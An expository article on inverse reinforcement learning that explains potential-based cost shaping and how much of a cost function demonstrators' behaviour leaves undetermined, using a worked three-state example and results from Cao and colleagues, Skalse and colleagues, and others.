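# Cost shaping and identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning

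## Costs, behaviour and shaping

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a cost function from behaviour. A cost function assigns a number to each step an agent takes, and the agent tries to keep the total low. Engineers call the problem inverse optimal control. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), Kalman asked in 1964 whether someone watching optimal control policies could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s to determine utility functions, and Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998.

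Russell observed that inverse reinforcement learning has no unique answer. One reason is potential shaping, in which an added term built from any function of the state changes the costs of individual steps without changing the best behaviour. Most authors in machine learning write about rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed, so each theorem about rewards is also a theorem about costs.

### States, actions and totals

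Researchers usually study the problem in a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probabilities that depend only on s and a. Those probabilities are the dynamics. The step has a cost c(s, a, s′), which may be negative. Later costs count for less: a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the cost once for every step of delay, so that a run of steps has the total

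c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 that falls ten steps from now adds only about 0.35.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The cost-to-go of a state under a policy is the expected total discounted cost from that state onwards. Q(s, a) usually denotes the expected total discounted cost of taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

A small example with three states, A, B and an end state G, and γ = 0.9 is enough for most of what follows. From A, the action "long" costs 1 and leads to B, and the action "short" costs 3 and leads straight to G. Moving from B to G costs 1. The total discounted cost from A is therefore 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 by the long route and 3 by the short route.

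An exactly optimal policy takes only actions with the lowest expected total cost, so here it always takes "long". It would do the same if "short" cost 2 or 200, so an exactly optimal demonstrator reveals very little about the size of the difference in cost.

People do not always act optimally, and much of the theory assumes an agent that is only soft-optimal. A soft-optimal policy minimises expected cost minus λ times the entropy of its choices. Entropy measures how spread out the choices are. It is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Cao and colleagues show that the resulting policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(−Q(s, a)/λ), where Q now also includes the entropy terms of later steps. Every action has positive probability, but worse actions are less likely, and the policy approaches exact optimality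 as λ shrinks to zero. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption is useful in practice because it lets the observer treat a demonstrator's poor actions as random mistakes, which would be impossible under a model of perfect optimality.

In the example only A offers a choice, so there is no later entropy to count. With λ = 1 the agent takes "long" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.1)), or about 75%, which gives odds of three to one. An observer who knows λ can calculate the gap of 1.1 between the two totals from those odds. Soft-optimal behaviour is much more informative than exactly optimal behaviour, but it still does not uniquely determine the cost.

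### The inverse problem

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy given a cost, while IRL tries to recover the cost from the policy or a record of it. If the record is long enough and keeps returning to every state and action, the observer can estimate the policy and the dynamics by counting. The share of visits to A on which the demonstrator chose "long" converges to the policy's probability of "long" there, and the share of times an action taken in a given state led to each next state converges to the transition probability. Cao and colleagues use this to separate the statistical problem from the main difficulty, which is identifying the cost even when the policy and the dynamics are known perfectly.

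One reason to infer a cost rather than just copy the demonstrator's policy is reuse. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard argument that a copied policy is tied to the dynamics in which the demonstrator acted, whereas a cost can in principle carry over to unseen dynamics. For example, a driver's trade-off between time, comfort and risk is still useful in another town, where a list of which way to turn at each junction is not. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that the cost can remain a useful basis for a different agent, even when that agent's problem has some additional states. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's strong version of the claim, that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

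Prediction is a related but separate use, and economists have worried about it the longest. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules will forecast badly under the new policy. Cao and colleagues apply this argument to IRL. They say that finding some cost that fits agents' behaviour may not be enough to predict what they will do in a changed environment, because the forecast depends on the costs they really face.

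Another reason to recover a reward is to learn what an agent is trying to achieve. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, listed two purposes for the method: acquiring skilled behaviour from a demonstrator and finding out what a natural system is optimising. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the second purpose to Ng and Russell's interest in reinforcement learning as a model of how humans and animals learn. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) claims only that the reward can sometimes give deeper insight into a task's structure than the policy does.

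Engineers also have the more mundane motive that costs are hard to write down. Gleave and Toyer mention that even putting a peg in a hole, guided by camera images, needs a non-trivial reward function. People can easily demonstrate walking and driving but find them hard to specify. An engineer who only wants the same behaviour in the same setting may be content with any cost that reproduces it, but such a cost may not be enough for forecasting, transfer or understanding.

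### Potential shaping

Choose any function Φ of the state and call it the potential. Potential shaping replaces the cost c with

c′(s, a, s′) = c(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping adds a state's potential, discounted by one step, to the agent's cost when the agent enters the state, and subtracts the potential when the agent leaves. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives much the same explanation, that each transition subtracts the potential that the previous one added.

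To see that nothing is left over, follow any path through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and add up the extra terms with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

= γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every intermediate term, such as γΦ(s₁), appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the sum telescopes. If the process runs forever with γ < 1 and a bounded potential (any potential on finitely many states is bounded), then γⁿΦ(sₙ) tends to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. This value depends only on the starting state, so the agent's actions cannot affect it.

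The argument holds for every path, so it also holds for averages over paths, whatever the dynamics. Shaping therefore lowers the cost-to-go of state s by exactly Φ(s) under every policy. Since this reduction is the same for all policies, it doesn't change which policy has the lowest cost or how much lower that cost is. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, since a policy that was 0.1 worse than the best before shaping is 0.1 worse afterwards.

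Shaping also leaves soft-optimal policies unchanged. Entropy depends on the policy, not the costs, so the quantity that a soft-optimal agent minimises also falls by Φ(s) for every policy. Gleave and Toyer prove the same result through the recursion for Q. Shaping lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action available in s, and this common shift cancels out of the formula for the action probabilities.

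Shaping the example with Φ(B) = 10 and Φ(A) = Φ(G) = 0 raises the cost of the step from A to B to 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Leaving B now costs 1 + 0 − 10 = −9, which is a gain for the agent. The long way still costs 10 + 0.9 × (−9) = 1.9 in total, and the short way still costs 3. Setting Φ(A) = 5 as well lowers both totals by 5, to −3.1 for the long way and −2 for the short way. The gap is still 1.1, so a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 still takes "long" 75% of the time.

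Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this invariance for exactly optimal policies. They also proved a converse, that any change other than potential shaping and multiplying all the costs by a positive constant may lead to suboptimal policies in some environment. People tend to quote this converse too loosely. It applies when nothing is known about the dynamics, and in one known environment many more changes can be harmless. Multiplying the costs by a positive constant can also change how a soft-optimal agent behaves. Doubling every cost in the example leaves "long" optimal but widens the gap to 2.2, and a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 would then take "long" 90% of the time instead of 75%.

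### Terminal states

The proof assumes an infinite path. Many tasks end after finitely many steps, so the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not vanish. This term depends on the final state and the number of steps, and the agent can influence both.

Suppose we also set Φ(G) = −20 in the example. The long way reaches G after two steps, which adds 0.81 × (−20) = −16.2 and brings its total cost to −14.3. The short way reaches G after one step, which adds 0.9 × (−20) = −18 and brings its total cost to −15. "Short" now has the lower total cost, so the shaping has changed the optimal policy.

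*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. In terms of costs, entering the first has a cost of 0 and entering the second has a cost of −100, so the agent should prefer the second. With potentials of −1000 and −10 respectively, the agent instead prefers the first for every γ above 10/99. Setting the potential to zero wherever a path stops fixes this, and it must be done whether the path reaches a goal or is cut off by a time limit. A state that ends one path may keep its ordinary potential on another path that passes through it.

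The shaping term needs to be applied to the final step too. Grześ had suggested leaving it off in earlier work but withdraws the suggestion here, and the three-state example shows what goes wrong without it. With Φ(B) = 10 and no shaping on the step into G, shaping raises the cost of entering B and no later term cancels the increase. The long way then costs 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9, against 3 for the short way.

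If the agent stays in G for ever and the shaping term continues to apply there, the later terms together exactly cancel the leftover, so Φ(G) can take any value. The usual convention rules out this continued shaping, because an end state costs nothing once the agent is in it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines potential shaping with Φ = 0 at terminal states. For the undiscounted case (γ = 1), Klassen's slides add a condition on the dynamics, that every policy must eventually reach a cost-free end state with probability 1. The potential there must again be zero.

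### From faster learning to inference

Ng and colleagues wanted to speed up learning, not to infer anything. An agent that learns by trial and error may wander for a long time before it first reaches a goal, so designers often add extra rewards for apparent progress. These rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, at first rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away. It rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point.

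Simple arithmetic shows why the agent goes in circles. Suppose each step costs 1 and the designer subtracts 3 from the cost of a step towards the goal. A step forward then costs −2 and a step back costs 1, so the agent gains 1 from every round trip and has no reason to reach the goal. With a potential, the step back adds the 3 back and costs 4, so the round trip costs 2, as it did without shaping. Single steps may still look favourable under potential shaping, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but no policy can gain by looping.

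The ideal potential for learning is the optimal cost-to-go, which in the example gives Φ(A) = 1.9 and Φ(B) = 1. The step from A to B then costs 1 + 0.9 − 1.9 = 0, the step from B to G also costs 0, and the short way costs 1.1. An agent that looks only one step ahead will now choose correctly. A designer who knew the cost-to-go would not need learning, so in practice the potential is a guess at it. For a grid in which each move costs 1 and goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 (and in a random one otherwise), Ng and colleagues divided the number of squares to the goal by 0.8. Their potentials, built from distances and subgoals, led to "substantial reductions in learning time", according to the 1999 abstract.

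Shaping of this kind is equivalent to changing the learner's initial estimates of Q. Wiewiora (2003) showed this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* for learners that update a table of Q estimates. Suppose one learner receives the shaping term, while another receives the plain costs but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates for each state s. Given the same experiences, the two make identical updates and, under almost any standard rule for choosing actions, choose each action with the same probability.

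For the designer, then, the theorem is a guarantee: add whatever potential helps, and the optimal behaviour will be the same. An observer doing IRL has the opposite interest. Behaviour is the only evidence, and the theorem describes a whole family of changes to the cost that leave no mark on it. All three of these cost functions fit the demonstrator in the example equally well:

| Potential | A to B | B to G | A to G | Total, "long" | Total, "short" |
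|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Φ(B) = 10 | 10 | −9 | 3 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Φ(A) = 1.9, Φ(B) = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

In the top row, the demonstrator mildly dislikes every step. In the middle row, the demonstrator hates entering B and is delighted to leave it, and in the bottom row dislikes only the short cut. Skalse and colleagues point out that no number of demonstrations can separate rewards that induce the same behaviour, as these three do. Because the demonstrator is soft-optimal, the behaviour also reveals the gap of 1.1, but all three rows have that gap. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) therefore addresses identification before estimation, and concludes that behaviour cannot determine the reward without further structure.

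An IRL algorithm may well return a shaped cost. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) analysed a simple version of their method in which the learned reward could be any function of state and action. At its optimum, this version returns the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. In the example, with λ = 1, this gives "long" a cost of 0.29, "short" a cost of 1.39 and the step out of B a cost of zero. These are the original costs shaped by the soft-optimal cost-to-go, so they are a valid answer to the inverse problem. They are also just the negative logarithms of the 75% and 25% probabilities, and Fu and colleagues warn that such a cost may stop producing good behaviour once the dynamics change.

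## How much of the cost behaviour leaves open

Researchers agree on how much ambiguity there is in inverse reinforcement learning, though not on what to do about it. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, the environment is known and the cost depends only on the state and action, behaviour determines the cost except for exactly one unknown number per state. An exactly optimal demonstrator leaves far more of the cost undetermined. Observing the demonstrator for longer doesn't reduce the ambiguity in either case.

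### Empty explanations

A cost function that is zero everywhere shows that behaviour does not determine the cost. Every policy then has the same total cost, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. The same is true of any other constant cost. Skalse and colleagues credit the zero-cost example to Ng and Russell's 2000 paper.

A demonstrator with no preferences would have no reason to choose the same action every time. Another cost function does account for consistent choices, but it is just as empty because it only restates the behaviour it is supposed to explain. It assigns zero cost to the demonstrator's action in each state and any positive cost to every other action. The demonstrator's policy then has a total cost of zero and every departure from it has a positive cost, so it is the only optimal policy. Cao and colleagues mention a similar function that rewards the agent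 for the observed actions and gives nothing for the others.

Cao and colleagues trace the underlying point to Kalman's 1964 paper. If a controller is exactly optimal, the observer learns only that the observed controls have the lowest total cost, and cannot rule out that other controls do equally well. In 2000, Ng and Russell went beyond such examples by describing all the state-only rewards under which a given deterministic policy is optimal. They then looked for a way to choose one of these rewards.

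### Every cost that fits a soft-optimal policy

For soft-optimal demonstrators the full set of candidates has a simple formula. Suppose for now that the cost c(s, a) depends only on the state and the action. Write w(s) for the soft cost-to-go of state s, which is the expected discounted total from s onwards, entropy terms included, when the demonstrator acts soft-optimally. The total for taking action a in state s is then

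Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γE[w(s′)],

where E[w(s′)] is the average of w over the states to which the action may lead. The demonstrator's probabilities are the quantities exp(−Q(s, a)/λ) divided by their sum over all the actions, and that sum equals exp(−w(s)/λ). The policy is therefore

π(a|s) = exp(−[Q(s, a) − w(s)]/λ).

Taking natural logarithms and rearranging gives

c(s, a) = w(s) − γE[w(s′)] − λ log π(a|s).

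The observer knows the policy and the dynamics, and we assume that γ and λ are known too. Only w is missing.

We have shown that the true cost has this form when w is the true soft cost-to-go. The theorem of Cao and colleagues adds the converse. For any function w of the state, the right-hand side is a cost with π as its soft-optimal policy and w as its soft cost-to-go.

To check this, we add γE[w(s′)] to both sides. The total for action a, Q(s, a), is then w(s) − λ log π(a|s), so exp(−Q(s, a)/λ) = exp(−w(s)/λ) π(a|s). Because the probabilities in a state add up to 1, summing over actions gives exp(−w(s)/λ). So w satisfies the equation for a soft cost-to-go, and dividing exp(−Q(s, a)/λ) by the sum gives π(a|s).

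Cao and colleagues then rule out any other solution W of the same equation by looking at the gap W − w. The gap in any state is a kind of average of the gaps one step later, each multiplied by γ. The largest gap therefore cannot exceed γ times itself, and since γ is less than 1, it cannot be positive. By the same argument, the smallest gap cannot be negative, so W and w are the same.

The three-state example shows how freely w can vary. The demonstrator, with λ = 1, takes "long" 75% of the time, and w(G) = 0 because G is an end state. The formula gives

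- "long": w(A) − 0.9w(B) + 0.29
- "short": w(A) + 1.39
- the step from B to G: w(B).

Setting w(A) = 1.61 and w(B) = 1 returns the original costs of 1, 3 and 1. Setting w(A) = −1.39 and w(B) = −10 gives "short" a cost of 0, "long" a cost of 7.9 and the step out of B a gain of 10. Under these costs the demonstrator accepts the cost of "long" to reach the gain that follows, and still takes "long" 75% of the time.

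If w is zero everywhere, the costs are just −λ log π(a|s), which is what the simple version of Fu, Luo and Levine's method returns. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly make an equivalent assumption by modelling the probability of an action as if it depended only on the action's immediate cost, as it would for a myopic demonstrator. By the theorem, some myopic cost always fits the data, so this assumption never conflicts with them.

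The policy depends on Q, which adds the immediate cost of an action to the value of the next state. The demonstrator may choose "long" because the step itself has a low cost or because B is a good state to be in, and behaviour reflects only the sum of the two. An observer who also learned w could calculate every cost.

### Counting what is missing

Cao and colleagues also illustrate the result with a count. On a grid of 16 squares with 4 moves in each, a cost for every move in every square makes 64 unknown numbers. The policy has four probabilities in each square, but only three are independent because they add up to 1. The policy therefore supplies 48 numbers, and 64 − 48 = 16 remain, one value of w for each square.

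Adding more actions does not reduce the number of undetermined values. With 10 moves in each of the 16 squares, there would be 160 unknowns and 144 independent probabilities, so 16 values would still be undetermined. The three-state example has three costs and one independent probability, which leaves two values undetermined, w(A) and w(B).

One of the 16 missing numbers is harmless. Raising w by k in every square raises every cost by (1 − γ)k, which doesn't change how the actions compare. The other 15 change the costs relative to one another.

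The count assumes that the observer knows λ. The policy depends on the costs only through their ratio to λ, so strong preferences with a lot of randomness produce the same policy as weak preferences with little. An observer who doesn't know λ usually has a seventeenth unknown, the overall scale of the costs. The count also assumes a single policy in a single environment. A second policy, from a demonstrator with the same cost but a different discount factor or different dynamics, can supply the missing equations.

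Cao and colleagues ran a numerical demonstration with 10 states and 5 actions, which gives 50 unknowns, of which the policy fixes 40. They generated the rewards and dynamics at random, set γ = 0.95 and λ = 1, and ruled out sampling error by giving their algorithm the exact policy and dynamics. From each of six random starting points, the algorithm adjusted a candidate reward and a candidate value function for 2,000 steps to match the policy. The resulting action probabilities were off by only about one in ten thousand, but the recovered rewards were wrong. A close fit to the demonstrator's policy is therefore no evidence that an algorithm has found the right cost.

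### Kalman's quadratic costs

Knowing the mathematical form of the cost narrows the possibilities but may not identify a single cost. Kalman had asked about quadratic costs, and Cao and colleagues study a version in which the state s and the action a are single numbers. A quadratic cost then has six coefficients, for s², sa, a², s, a and the constant term. The next state is a linear function of s and a plus random noise. A soft-optimal agent draws its action from a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of the state, so three numbers determine its policy, namely the slope and intercept of that line and the spread around it. Since the policy supplies only three numbers to determine six cost coefficients, three degrees of freedom remain, and these are the coefficients of a quadratic w.

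As an illustration, let s be a car's distance from the centre of its lane and a the driver's correction. Each step moves the car to s + a plus a small random disturbance, and γ = 0.9. The driver on average corrects half of the error, so the mean action is −s/2, with variance λ/2. One cost that produces this behaviour is

0.31s² + 0.5a².

A driver with this cost dislikes being off-centre and dislikes steering. Another is

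(a + s/2)².

A driver with this cost does not care where the car is and only dislikes departing from a habit of correcting half of any error. Apart from added constants, the formula for c gives the first cost when w is 0.56s² and the second when w is zero. Both costs are quadratic. The two drivers steer identically on this road and make errors equally often, so observing them there cannot show which one cares about staying in the lane.

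### Exactly optimal demonstrators

An exactly optimal demonstrator gives the observer inequalities instead of equations. Suppose each square of the 16-square grid has one best move. The observer learns that this move has a lower total cost than each of the other three, which makes 48 inequalities across the grid. These rule out some candidates, but all 64 costs can still vary within limits.

In the three-state example, an observer of the soft-optimal demonstrator learns that the cost of "short", minus the cost of "long", minus 0.9 times the cost of leaving B, equals 1.1. If we treat each cost function as a point in three-dimensional space, the candidates that satisfy this equation form a plane. An observer of an exactly optimal demonstrator learns only that the same quantity is positive, so the candidates fill half of the space.

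Skalse and colleagues describe the set of candidates exactly. Put in terms of costs, a cost function makes the same actions optimal as the true one if and only if it has the form

c(s, a) = Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)] + d(s, a),

where Ψ is any function of the state, and the penalty d(s, a) is zero for the optimal actions and positive for all the others. Ψ turns out to be the optimal cost-to-go under the new cost.

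This is the formula for soft-optimal policies with Ψ in place of w and d(s, a) in place of −λ log π(a|s). In both cases, the cost is the difference between the current and later values of a freely chosen function of the state, plus a penalty for each action. A soft-optimal demonstrator's choices determine the size of every penalty, whereas those of an exactly optimal demonstrator determine only which penalties are zero.

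Behaviour does not determine the scale of the cost, because doubling Ψ and d doubles the cost without changing which actions are optimal. The observer can also rescale each penalty separately, so a penalty of 1 for one wrong turn and 1,000 for another fits the behaviour just as well as the reverse. In a single known environment, shaping and scaling therefore account for only a small part of what an exactly optimal policy leaves open.

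The result relies on two assumptions about the demonstrator. One is that it takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Without this assumption, an action the demonstrator never takes might be just as good as the observed one, and the all-zero cost is again consistent with any policy. Skalse and colleagues concede that the assumption may be demanding, but they think its failure does little harm when the aim is to compute a good policy. The observer may then wrongly reject an equally good action, but will not mistake a worse action for an optimal one.

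The other assumption is that the policy depends only on which actions are optimal. Without it, a demonstrator with two equally good actions could choose between them with a probability whose decimal digits encode the entire cost function.

A soft-optimal demonstrator's mistakes are informative only because their frequency depends on the costs. If a demonstrator chose at random one time in ten, regardless of the costs, and otherwise acted optimally, the observer would learn no more than from a demonstrator that always acted optimally.

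Many IRL methods use a different model of mistakes, the Boltzmann-rational policy. An agent following this policy also chooses worse actions with exponentially lower probability, but it evaluates each action as if it will make no mistakes afterwards. Skalse and colleagues prove that exactly the same changes to the cost are undetectable from a Boltzmann-rational policy as from a soft-optimal one.

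### Costs that depend on the next state

Some costs depend on how an action turns out. In a variant of the example, "short" is an icy track that leads to G with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.2. The track might cost 3 whatever happens, or it might cost 1 if the agent reaches G and 11 if it slips to B, which averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3. The demonstrator chooses before knowing the outcome and cares only about the expected total, so behaviour is the same in both cases and the observer cannot tell whether the demonstrator minds slipping.

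Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, and the name used here is successor redistribution. It changes the costs of the possible next states without changing the expected cost for any state and action. It also includes any change to the cost of a transition that never happens. For example, "Long" never leads straight to G, so that transition can have any cost.

With successor redistribution added to potential shaping, Skalse and colleagues can list exactly what each kind of evidence leaves open, even with unlimited data:

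| What the observer knows | Changes to the cost that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Q for every state and action | Successor redistribution |
| A soft-optimal policy | Successor redistribution and potential shaping |
| An exactly optimal policy | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Paths taken by a soft-optimal demonstrator | Successor redistribution, potential shaping, and any change to steps that no path from the start can include |
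| Paths taken by an exactly optimal demonstrator | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal in the states visited |

The row for Q shows where each part of the ambiguity comes from. The soft Q determines w, and together they give the expected cost of each action, Q(s, a) − γE[w(s′)]. Potential shaping is therefore detectable from Q, since it lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s). But Q depends on an action's cost only through its expected value, so neither Q nor anything calculated from it, including the policy, can reveal how that cost is divided among the next states.

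Potential shaping can't be detected from the policy because it shifts Q by the same amount for every action in a state, and that shift cancels out when Q is converted to action probabilities. Skalse and colleagues show that any such shift, by an amount B(s), corresponds to potential shaping with Φ = −B, possibly combined with successor redistribution, and that any other change to the cost changes the probabilities.

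If a cost on the grid can also depend on the next square, there are 16 × 4 × 16 = 1,024 unknowns. The policy still supplies only 48 numbers, which leaves 976 undetermined. Of these, 16 come from the potential. The other 960 come from successor redistribution, since each of the 64 combinations of square and move has 16 costs and only their average affects behaviour. These 960 all belong to jumps that never happen, unless moves can slip, in which case some belong to jumps that do happen.

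This also reconciles two statements that seem to contradict each other. Cao and colleagues remark that shaping potentials do not describe all the rewards that fit a given policy under fixed dynamics. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, concludes that the reward is identifiable up to a state-dependent potential, and attributes this theorem partly to Cao and colleagues. Both statements are correct because "potential" refers to a slightly different change in each.

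On the icy track, suppose "short" has a cost of 3 and the potential is Φ(B) = 10 and zero elsewhere. Potential shaping in its original form leaves the cost at 3 if the agent reaches G and raises it to 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 if the agent reaches B. The new cost depends on the next state, so it falls outside the class c(s, a) in which Cao and colleagues work. Its average is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.8. A cost of 4.8 for either next state produces the same behaviour and stays within the class, but no potential alone can change a flat 3 to a flat 4.8 while leaving the other costs at their shaped values. That also requires a successor redistribution, which changes 3 and 12 to 4.8 and 4.8.

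In the class c(s, a), the natural change is therefore an averaged potential, γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). By the formula for soft-optimal policies, any two costs in this class that fit the same policy differ by an averaged potential. Subtracting one cost from the other cancels the term −λ log π(a|s) and leaves an averaged potential with Φ equal to plus or minus the difference between their soft costs-to-go, w₁ and w₂. Kang's theorem uses this averaged form. Successor redistribution does not arise in this class, as Skalse and colleagues note, because the cost does not depend on the next state. When transitions are deterministic, averaging changes nothing, so the two meanings of "potential" coincide.

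### States the demonstrator never visits

A real observer sees paths rather than a complete policy. The difference is small for a soft-optimal demonstrator, which takes every action with positive probability and so eventually visits every state reachable from its starting point. The observer lacks information only about states that can't be reached from there.

An exactly optimal demonstrator may leave large parts of the environment unvisited. Suppose that in the original three-state example a third action leads from A to a new region C, and that the demonstrator never takes it. Skalse and colleagues show that the costs inside C are then almost unconstrained. The observer knows only that going there is not worthwhile. If C contains a gain of 100 that the agent can collect on arrival, its discounted value at A is 90, so the step into C must cost more than 91.9 for the total to exceed the 1.9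 of the long way. The behaviour is consistent with a large gain in C and a high entry cost, but also with little gain and a low entry cost. The observer also cannot tell what the demonstrator would do after arriving in C by accident.

### An older theorem in economics

Economists had the main result almost two decades before machine learning researchers did. Kang credits it to Magnac and Thesmar, who published it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice models. Economists use these models to infer people's preferences from repeated choices, such as which jobs to accept. According to Kang, Magnac and Thesmar proved that adding an averaged potential leaves the choice probabilities unchanged and that essentially no other change does. Cao and colleagues later stated the corresponding result for soft-optimal policies.

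The economic model looks different because its agents do not make mistakes. At each step, every action comes with a random bonus or penalty, called a shock, that only the agent sees. The agent takes these shocks into account and chooses the best action, so its choices look random only to the observer. For example, a worker may turn down a better-paid job because of the commute, which the economist's data do not include.

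Kang proves that the two models are equivalent when the shocks have mean zero, are independent across actions and dates, and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) of unit scale, with λ = 1 in the soft-optimal model. In the three-state example, the agent at A compares two sums, −1.9 plus one shock for "long" and −3 plus another for the alternative. With Gumbel shocks, the probability that "long" has the larger sum is 1/(1 + e^(−1.1)), or 75% as before. The expected value of the larger sum is −1.61, the negative of A's soft cost-to-go. The same equality holds in every state, so the two models have the same equations for Q and the same distribution of paths.

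Because of the equivalence, the same ambiguity, one number per state, also arises for agents who always choose the best option given everything they know. It is therefore not just a by-product of assuming that people act randomly. Economists usually deal with it by treating the cost of one action in each state as known.

### Continuous states and limited features

Cao and colleagues proved their theorem for finitely many states and actions, and expected it to extend to continuous ones with some technical care. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) give a proof for very general spaces, including continuous positions and steering angles. They show that in tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the reward may change from step to step, two rewards lead to the same distribution of paths if and only if they differ by an averaged potential, apart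 from changes that affect the demonstrator's path with probability zero.

Those exceptions include the unreachable states of the finite case and another kind that arises only in continuous spaces. For example, a car has zero probability of being exactly 20 centimetres from the centre of the lane, so changing the reward at that single point has no effect on behaviour.

Because the cost may change from step to step, the potential may too, so the ambiguity grows with the length of the task. In the 16-square grid, a task of 10 steps has 640 unknown costs. The policy, which may also change at each step, supplies 480 constraints, which leaves 160 degrees of freedom. The potential must be zero after the last step, as it must at an end state.

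Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also treat a case closer to engineering practice, in which the reward is a weighted sum of a few features and only the weights are unknown. A change in the weights leaves the distribution of paths unchanged, and so cannot be detected by the observer, if and only if the resulting change in the reward is an averaged potential, again ignoring events of probability zero.

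Behaviour can fail to determine a cost function that has only two weights. In the original three-state example, let the cost be a charge for every step plus a surcharge for "short", with true values of 1 and 2. Two steps on the long way cost 1.9 times the charge after discounting, so the gap between the routes is the surcharge minus 0.9 times the charge. The demonstrator's choices establish that this gap is 1.1. A charge of 0 with a surcharge of 1.1 gives the same gap, as does a charge of 10 with a surcharge of 10.1. The observer therefore cannot tell whether the demonstrator minds taking steps.

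Other features may have no combination that equals an averaged potential, in which case the behaviour determines all the weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the same changes to the weights are undetectable whatever the true weights are. Before collecting any demonstrations, an engineer who knows the features and the dynamics can therefore work out what will remain ambiguous.

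## The case for leaving the ambiguity alone

When demonstrations are consistent with several costs, the choice among them may not matter. If the aim is to reproduce a soft-optimal demonstrator's behaviour in the same environment, any of these costs will do, because they all produce that behaviour. Gleave and Toyer say that potential shaping and changes of scale never change the optimal policy "and so may be ignored".

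### Ambiguity tolerance

Skalse and colleagues formalize this idea as ambiguity tolerance. Let f(c) be the unlimited data that a demonstrator with cost c would produce, and let g(c) be what the user wants to compute from c. The data suffice if any two costs with the same f also have the same g. The user can then work with any cost that fits the data.

In the three-state example, we can tell from the soft-optimal demonstrator's choices that "long" has the lower total cost from A, since this is true under every candidate. We can also predict that the demonstrator will take "long" 75% of the time. But we can't tell whether the demonstrator minds entering B, because the cost of that step differs between candidates.

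An exactly optimal demonstrator's choices suffice for fewer purposes. They show which route is better but not how often a soft-optimal agent would take it. They are still enough to compute an optimal policy, and Skalse and colleagues find that the ambiguity in almost every kind of data they study does not prevent this. The exception is error-free comparisons between paths, which reveal only the order of the paths' totals. That order is not enough when outcomes are uncertain, because someone choosing between a safe route and a gamble on a better or a worse one needs to know how much better and how much worse.

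These results assume a fixed environment, and a shaped cost may fail under new dynamics. They also assume that the user's learning algorithm finds an optimal policy. Real algorithms often stop short of one, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies. Potential shaping preserves that ranking, but the larger ambiguity left by an exactly optimal demonstrator does not. A cost learned from such a demonstrator might put only a tiny penalty on a disastrous wrong turn, which a slightly imperfect learner might then take.

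Some changes that look harmless can alter the agent's behaviour. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling travel, warns that adding a constant to every step is safe only when the length of the task is fixed or otherwise controlled. In the three-state example, adding 2 to every step raises the total cost of "long" from 1.9 to 5.7 and that of "short" from 3 to 5. The agent now prefers "short" because it has fewer steps to which the constant is added.

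### Guided cost learning

Robotics offers a test of how well an engineer can do without settling the ambiguity. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, trained neural networks to represent the costs behind human demonstrations and used them to control a real robot arm. Their model gives each path τ the probability

p(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z,

where c(τ) is the sum of the step costs along the path, without discounting, and the normalising constant Z is the sum of exp(−c(τ)) over all possible paths. In the three-state example the undiscounted totals are 2 for "long" and 3 for "short". Z is then e⁻² + e⁻³ = 0.185, and the demonstrator takes "long" 73% of the time.

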